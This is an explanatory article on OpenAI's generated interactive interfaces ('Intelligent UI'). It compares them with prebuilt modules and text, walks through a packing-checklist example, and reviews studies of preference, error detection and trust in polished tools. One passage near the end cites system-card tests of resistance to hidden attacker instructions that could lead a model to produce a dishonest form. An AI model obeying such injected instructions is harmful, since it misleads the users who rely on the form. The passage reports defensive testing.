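### Prebuilt modules and newly composed interfaces

One of OpenAI's learning modules from March 2026 could look the same on screen as an Intelligent UI answer, but they are made differently. For a prebuilt module on pendulums, OpenAI's staff would decide in advance what the pendulum looks like and how it moves. When a student asked about pendulums, ChatGPT would only have to select the module and perhaps set the starting length. For an Intelligent UI answer, GPT-6 composes the interface for that one question, including the pendulum's appearance, motion and starting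 length.

The main difference in reliability is how people find and fix mistakes. Suppose 3% of designs have a serious fault, whichever method produces them. About two of 70 prebuilt modules would be faulty, and testers could check all 70 and fix the two faulty ones for everyone. If GPT-6 composed 10,000 separate interfaces, about 300 would be faulty. Each might have a different fault that only one person sees, and fixing one wouldn't necessarily help with the other 299.

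The real fault rates probably differ, since a module that thousands of students have used should have fewer faults than one made a few seconds ago. But a prebuilt module is only reliable for the question it was designed to answer. If someone asks why a grandfather clock runs slow in summer, a standard pendulum module can show that a longer pendulum swings more slowly, but it may have no control for temperature. GPT-6 could add one, but it might get the pendulum's rate of expansion wrong.

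The state of a prebuilt module is also easier to save, because its designers know every field in advance. A newly composed list can change in ways nobody planned for. Suppose a packing list starts with "passport" and "charger", the user has ticked only the charger, and the app stores this as "item 2 is ticked". If the user then asks ChatGPT to put sunscreen at the top, the passport becomes item 2 and appears to be packed. Giving every item a permanent label would prevent this, as long as GPT-6 kept the same labels when it revised the list.

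Intelligent UI falls somewhere between the two methods, since GPT-6 arranges existing components in new ways. This may be why checklists can keep their ticks after a refresh. OpenAI could build saving into the checklist component once, and it would then work in every new list. Saving the ticks wouldn't fix mistakes in the list itself, such as a missing passport on a packing list.

### A packing checklist over three days

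Suppose someone is flying on Saturday morning and asks ChatGPT on Thursday for a packing checklist. The list has 20 items, and the traveler packs six of them that evening and ticks them off.

This is the best time to test the list, because losing six ticks hardly matters. The traveler reloads the page and checks that the six items are still ticked, then opens the same chat on a phone. If the chat isn't there, the phone may be using a different account, because each account has its own chats. Since 30 October, OpenAI has been rolling out a way to stay signed in to two accounts in the mobile apps. If the chat is there but the ticks aren't, the traveler should use the list on only one device.

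On Friday the traveler ticks seven more items, for a total of 13. The forecast changes to rain, so they ask ChatGPT in the same chat to add a raincoat and waterproof shoes. The list should now have 22 items, with 13 ticked and nine left. If ChatGPT adds a second list below the first, the traveler should use only one of them. A tick could move to the wrong item without changing the total, so it helps to compare the ticks with what is in the suitcase.

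By Saturday only the toothbrush, the phone charger and a few other things should be left. The traveler may need the list in a taxi or an airport with a poor connection, where the chat might not load. A screenshot before leaving solves that problem. Other information belongs outside the chat from the start:

| What to save | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The full list as plain text | A notes app | It can go into a new chat before the next trip |
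| Booking reference and passport details | The airline's app and the passport itself | The checklist only needs the word "passport" |
| Names and doses of medicines | The pharmacy label or a written note | A revised list could leave out a line |
| Check-in and departure times | The phone's calendar, with an alert | A checklist may not send reminders |

If two people are packing together, a shared notes app is safer than a link to the chat. The link might show the second person an old copy of the list, or the first person might not see what the second ticks off. Some Pro, Business and Enterprise users can also use Pages, which are shared documents that can include interactive content. People who can open a Page see whatever its owner adds to it, but they can't open the owner's private chats.

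The traveler should also copy anything worth keeping before deleting the chat, since the checklist may disappear with it.

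## Whether generated interfaces serve people better than text

An interactive packing checklist can save every tick and still be no more useful than the same 20 items in an ordinary message. Researchers have mostly compared generated interfaces with text by asking people which answer they prefer, but people can prefer an answer that takes longer to use or leaves them with the wrong idea. A few studies have measured outcomes other than preference, such as whether people notice a mistake. These studies all used systems other than Intelligent UI, so they are only indirect evidence about GPT-6.

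### Preferences in the Stanford study

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, compared chat answers with interfaces from a system they had built at Stanford University. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 write 100 test prompts on ten topics. Half were under 15 words, and the other half included goals and background. Some were questions, such as how to get better at public speaking, and others were requests for a tool, such as a way to visualize a company's sales.

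Three paid annotators tried each pair of answers to a prompt and chose the one they preferred, overall and on seven separate qualities. The majority decided. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.525, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The interface won 84% of comparisons with chat answers written by Claude 3.7 and lost 12%. (The paper's "72% improvement" is the difference between these figures.) It won only 69% of comparisons with answers written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and lost 30%. The same system made the interfaces both times, so GPT-4o's better text probably explains most of the change. Claude was also at a disadvantage because the researchers reduced its responses to text. About a quarter had included a separate document or tool, and some of those answers may have made less sense without it.

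The results against GPT-4o differ a lot between qualities:

| Quality | Preferred the interface | Preferred chat |
|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal | 80% | 13% |
| Satisfaction with the experience | 70% | 24% |
| Usability | 65% | 28% |
| Fit with the request | 57% | 32% |
| Ease of learning to use it | 55% | 35% |
| Clarity of the information | 54% | 38% |
| Efficiency for the task | 54% | 41% |

The interfaces' lead was largest on looks and smallest on efficiency, so someone who wants to finish a task quickly can expect less from them than the overall result suggests.

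Annotators chose the interface 93.8% of the time for data analysis and 87.5% for business strategy, but only 50% for advanced AI and machine learning, where explanations tend to be mathematical. With just ten prompts per topic, a few different judgments would change these rates noticeably. Interfaces also did better on interactive tasks (80%) than in general conversation (73%), and on detailed prompts (80%) than on short ones (73%).

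Text worked well for easy questions. One annotator preferred the chat answer about designing a high-school mathematics curriculum because it laid out the steps clearly. Another found the generated app complicated and unfamiliar compared with a chatbot. When the request was harder, to create a training program for healthcare workers, an annotator liked how the interface broke the information into manageable steps.

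The result was much closer when people judged answers to their own questions. Chen and colleagues asked each of 76 participants for five questions of the kind they usually put to a chatbot. Participants preferred the interface for 50.8% of the 380 questions and chat for 41.1%, or about 193 to 156. If each of these choices were an independent coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. But one person's five judgments are unlikely to be independent, which makes the evidence weaker. About 30% of participants chose the interface for at least four of their questions, while 18% chose chat that often.

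This second test is probably the better guide to everyday use, since nobody had to imagine wanting the answer. In it, the Stanford system made an interface for every question, which was the wrong choice for 41% of them. A model that chose between the same two answers would do better than one that always made an interface if it chose correctly for more than about 55% of the questions on which people had a preference. That threshold isn't high, but OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-6 chooses the right format.

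### Google's pages written from scratch

Google's system writes a whole web page for each prompt. Google began offering it in the Gemini app and in Search in November 2025, and *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. The full paper, *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), compares the generated pages with four alternatives: a chat answer with the usual headings and tables, a chat answer in plain text, the top Google Search result, and a page that a freelance web developer made for the prompt. Each developer's page took three to five hours and cost $100 to $130.

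The researchers took 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and dropped eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They also put together 100 prompts of their own, mostly requests for information. Two raters compared each pair of answers. In each table cell, the first figure is the share who preferred the generated page and the second is the share who preferred the alternative. The rest had no preference.

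| Alternative | LMArena prompts | Information prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's page | 35.3% to 50.0% | 30.0% to 55.5% |
| Formatted chat answer | 82.8% to 13.9% | 90.5% to 6.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0% to 6.7% | 73.5% to 19.0% |
| Plain text | 97.0% to 3.0% | 95.5% to 3.5% |

Google describes its pages as at least comparable to the developers' work in half of cases. That half includes the 14.7% of LMArena comparisons in which raters had no preference. The result is still strong for pages made without human labor, although the developers were freelancers working to a fixed brief, with no chance to test their pages with users and improve them.

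Google prepared the pages in advance and didn't tell the raters how long each one had taken, so speed couldn't affect their choices. In normal use, a page could take a minute or two, though streaming cut the wait before people could start using it by about half. One of the information prompts was "is 897 prime?", and few people would wait even 30 seconds for a web page with the answer.

Accuracy is the other limit. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledged "occasional inaccuracies" when they introduced the system, and the paper adds that the code can have faults. The ratings measured which answer people preferred, not whether each fact was right, so a page with a wrong date in its timeline could easily have won.

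Google also didn't test whether a model can recognize when an interface isn't needed. The paper includes instructions from an early prototype, which told the model to build an interactive application even when someone only asked for the time in Tel Aviv. With instructions like these, a high average can include many pages that nobody needed. OpenAI has tried to address this problem by training GPT-6 to recognize such cases.

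### Finding mistakes, learning and saving effort

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing understanding in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave university students step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems and asked whether each was correct and, if not, where it went wrong. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. One format was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and showed the solution as text divided into steps with colored numbers, as lines resembling computer code, or as a diagram connecting each quantity to the next.

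The researchers put the same errors into every format, so students with an interactive version didn't get better mathematics. The results for 125 students were:

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
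| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat text on both measures of accuracy, by margins that chance would not readily explain. The differences in time between individual formats could easily be due to chance.

The accuracy scores in the first column are weaker evidence than the error-location scores in the second, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90% for accuracy, which is better than the average for any format, but couldn't have found the faulty steps that way. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake. It doesn't affect the separate comparisons with text, which have their own values.

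Students found the code-like format the most engaging, but scores were highest with the diagram. The difference in accuracy between the two was small enough to be chance, so this is at most a hint that the format people enjoy most may not be the one they perform best with.

Finding an error in front of you is also different from learning something you can use later. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) compared students who studied new topics with a language model and with a search engine. It found that the two groups worked very differently but found no difference in what they learned. The study didn't test generated interfaces, so it can't show whether a bicycle diagram teaches more than a paragraph. But it is a good reason not to treat a student's time with the sliders as proof of learning.

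Generated interfaces may reduce the number of messages people need to send. *When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026) compared forms and other generated interfaces with text versions of the same tasks. For each task, three reviewers used the interface and three typed their answers. Reviewers needed an average of 1.2 rounds with the interface and 3.4 with text, where a round is one message or submission and the reply to it.

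That comparison included only tasks whose interface had worked in all three sessions. A pessimistic assumption is that a broken interface takes the usual 1.2 rounds and the user then has to start again in text. If a fraction *f* of interfaces break, the average becomes 1.2 + 3.4*f* rounds, which stays below text's 3.4 until *f* reaches about 65%. Interfaces could therefore still take fewer rounds on average even if many of them visibly failed. That might not be true if they failed in ways users don't notice, such as a form losing one of their answers.

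A language model wrote each text version by converting the finished interface into words, including its empty fields. A model answering in text from the start might have asked fewer questions, and a user could have answered several in one message. Fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less time, because filling in one long form can take longer than writing three short replies.

Even if most people prefer generated interfaces, text could serve some people better when those interfaces aren't accessible. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (Sawicki, Leś and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed sample interfaces by three models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. The models produced well-organized layouts but had trouble meeting accessibility standards and making the interactive parts work. They date from January 2025, and GPT-6's component library should help it avoid some of these faults,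 but GPT-6 still has to write useful labels. Without them, someone using a screen reader may not be able to tell what a slider controls.

### Whether polish earns too much trust

The main objection to interactive answers is that a polished tool can make a wrong answer look authoritative, and the preference studies give this some support. When annotators in the Stanford study commented on credibility or professionalism, 86.5% preferred the interface. One annotator, comparing two answers about how to conduct market research, thought the interface gave "the more sound advice". But many annotators found both answers reasonable, and Chen and colleagues concluded that much of the difference came from presentation.

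The comments can't prove this, because the two answers contained different words, and some of the advice in the interfaces may have been better. But the Google data gives another reason to suspect it. Google's raters preferred a formatted chat answer to plain text by 81.1% to 1.1% on the LMArena prompts. Headings and tables make text easier to read, but a gap that large suggests that presentation strongly influences raters. Neither study tested whether people were more likely to believe a false statement when it looked better.

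Defenders of interactive answers can argue that adjustable inputs show readers the assumptions behind a result. If ChatGPT writes that a heat pump would save a household £50 a year, the reader may not think to ask what electricity price it assumed. A calculator with a field for the price shows the assumption and lets the reader correct it.

This reply is right only about the inputs that appear on the screen. Suppose the house needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year, which its gas boiler supplies for £800. At 25p per kWh of electricity, a heat pump that produces 4 kWh of heat for each kWh it uses would cost £750 to run. One that produces only 3 would cost £1,000. If GPT-6 builds the 4 into the formula and gives the user only a price field, the calculator will show a £50 saving to someone whose heat pump produces 3 and who would lose £200. The result will change sensibly each time the user tries a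 new electricity price, so they may trust it more than they would have trusted a sentence, without having seen the efficiency figure that matters most.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the students who checked mathematics. They caught more errors in the polished formats, so polish doesn't automatically make people less critical. However, Zhou and colleagues had told them to look for errors, and the interfaces showed every step of the reasoning. A person using ChatGPT to plan a budget usually has neither advantage. Because so few of the solutions were correct, the experiment also provides little evidence on whether interactive formats help people accept right answers.

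The objection therefore seems stronger against a calculator that shows only inputs and a result than against one that also shows its working. A confidently worded paragraph can leave the same assumption about the heat pump unstated, so the objection doesn't always favor text. Showing the formula and assumptions next to the result would remove much of the problem, though it would make the tool less elegant.

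### What OpenAI has published about quality

OpenAI said it evaluated clarity, usefulness and completeness, but did not give the scores. It has also admitted that the model's design judgment needs work. This is consistent with the reviews, but it doesn't show how often poor judgment spoils an answer.

OpenAI's system cards describe how it tested a model's safety. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, more than a month before Intelligent UI, and covers a model that doesn't have the feature in Chat. The seven main points in its overview are about matters such as cyberattacks, alignment and risky requests, and none concerns the quality of generated interfaces.

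Sol and Luna matter more here because they made the interactive answers at launch. OpenAI added an appendix about them to the Astra card on 22 September, two weeks before the rollout. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists an October 2026 update for the two models, which is more likely to include tests of the new feature. Safety tests would answer only part of the question anyway. The Astra card's main benchmarks for difficult requests check whether a response breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so a confusing chart of electricity bills would pass.

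One result in the card is relevant to interfaces, because an attacker's hidden instructions could make a model produce a dishonest form. In OpenAI's tests, the rate at which the model resisted such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. That is a large improvement, but it is for Astra, and the tests measured resistance to malicious instructions in general, not dishonest forms.

Independent trials of Intelligent UI since October have been small. Of Pathak's four tools, the Formula 1 app was incomplete and the coffee timer didn't work. If the four requests had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Pathak's trial was useful for finding what can go wrong, but a reasonable estimate of the failure rate would need hundreds of requests. A proper comparison would also give the same requests to GPT-6 with instructions to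 answer only in text.

### How far the results carry over to GPT-6

The finding most likely to apply to Intelligent UI is that people prefer generated interfaces to text for requests with a lot of structured information. People in the Stanford study preferred them by a wide margin, and this fits the reasons for using a chart or a table. The size of the preference is much less certain.

A generated interface's lead over text depends partly on how good the text is. In the Stanford study, replacing Claude 3.7's chat answers with GPT-4o's cut the interface's lead from 72 percentage points to 39. GPT-6 presumably writes better text than either model, which would reduce the lead further, but it should also make better interfaces. Nobody can tell from the older results which has improved more.

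The Stanford system also spent longer on its interfaces than ChatGPT can. It produced several candidates, had a language model score them, and improved the best one for up to five rounds, which could take minutes. Annotators preferred the full system by 78% to 17% over a simpler version that wrote each interface only once and used a fixed set of scoring criteria. ChatGPT streams its answers, so it can't redo an interface five times before the user sees the first part. GPT-6 may not need those revisions, but the difference makes the 84% a doubtful forecast for Intelligent UI.

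The raters in Google's study ignored a delay that would have annoyed real users. Intelligent UI has a shorter delay, at least for simple tools. Pathak's bill splitter appeared in a couple of seconds. But Google's model could write any page, which Leviathan and colleagues contrast with "Templated UI", in which a model fills in ready-made widgets from a fixed library. Intelligent UI is somewhere between the two, so its answers may be more dependable than Google's pages but less impressive.

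The mathematics experiment is closer to Intelligent UI in this respect, because its interfaces followed fixed templates. However, people designed those templates for one purpose, while GPT-6 has to arrange its components for whatever the user asks. Good results with a carefully designed diagram are therefore better evidence of what an interactive answer can achieve than of what GPT-6 will usually produce.

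Building an interface from separate parts may also make it easier to reuse. *TaskArtisan* (2026) had 12 professionals compare a system of small, connectable tools with Claude's Artifacts, which are self-contained documents and apps. Participants found the small tools easier to reuse because they could change one without changing the rest. Intelligent UI also uses components, but users can't necessarily take one out of an answer and connect it to another, so they may not get the same benefit when they want to reuse something like last month's budget chart.

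Results for a strong model may not apply to the light one free users get. When Google tried its method with several Gemini models on the LMArena prompts, the lightest, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, produced output errors 60% of the time, and Gemini 3 produced none. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer light model, also produced none, and Flash-Lite had errors only 1% of the time on the information prompts. Luna is far newer than any of these models, so free users needn't expect broken interfaces. They may still get plainer or less useful ones, since raters preferred Gemini 3's pages to 2.5 Flash's even though both worked.
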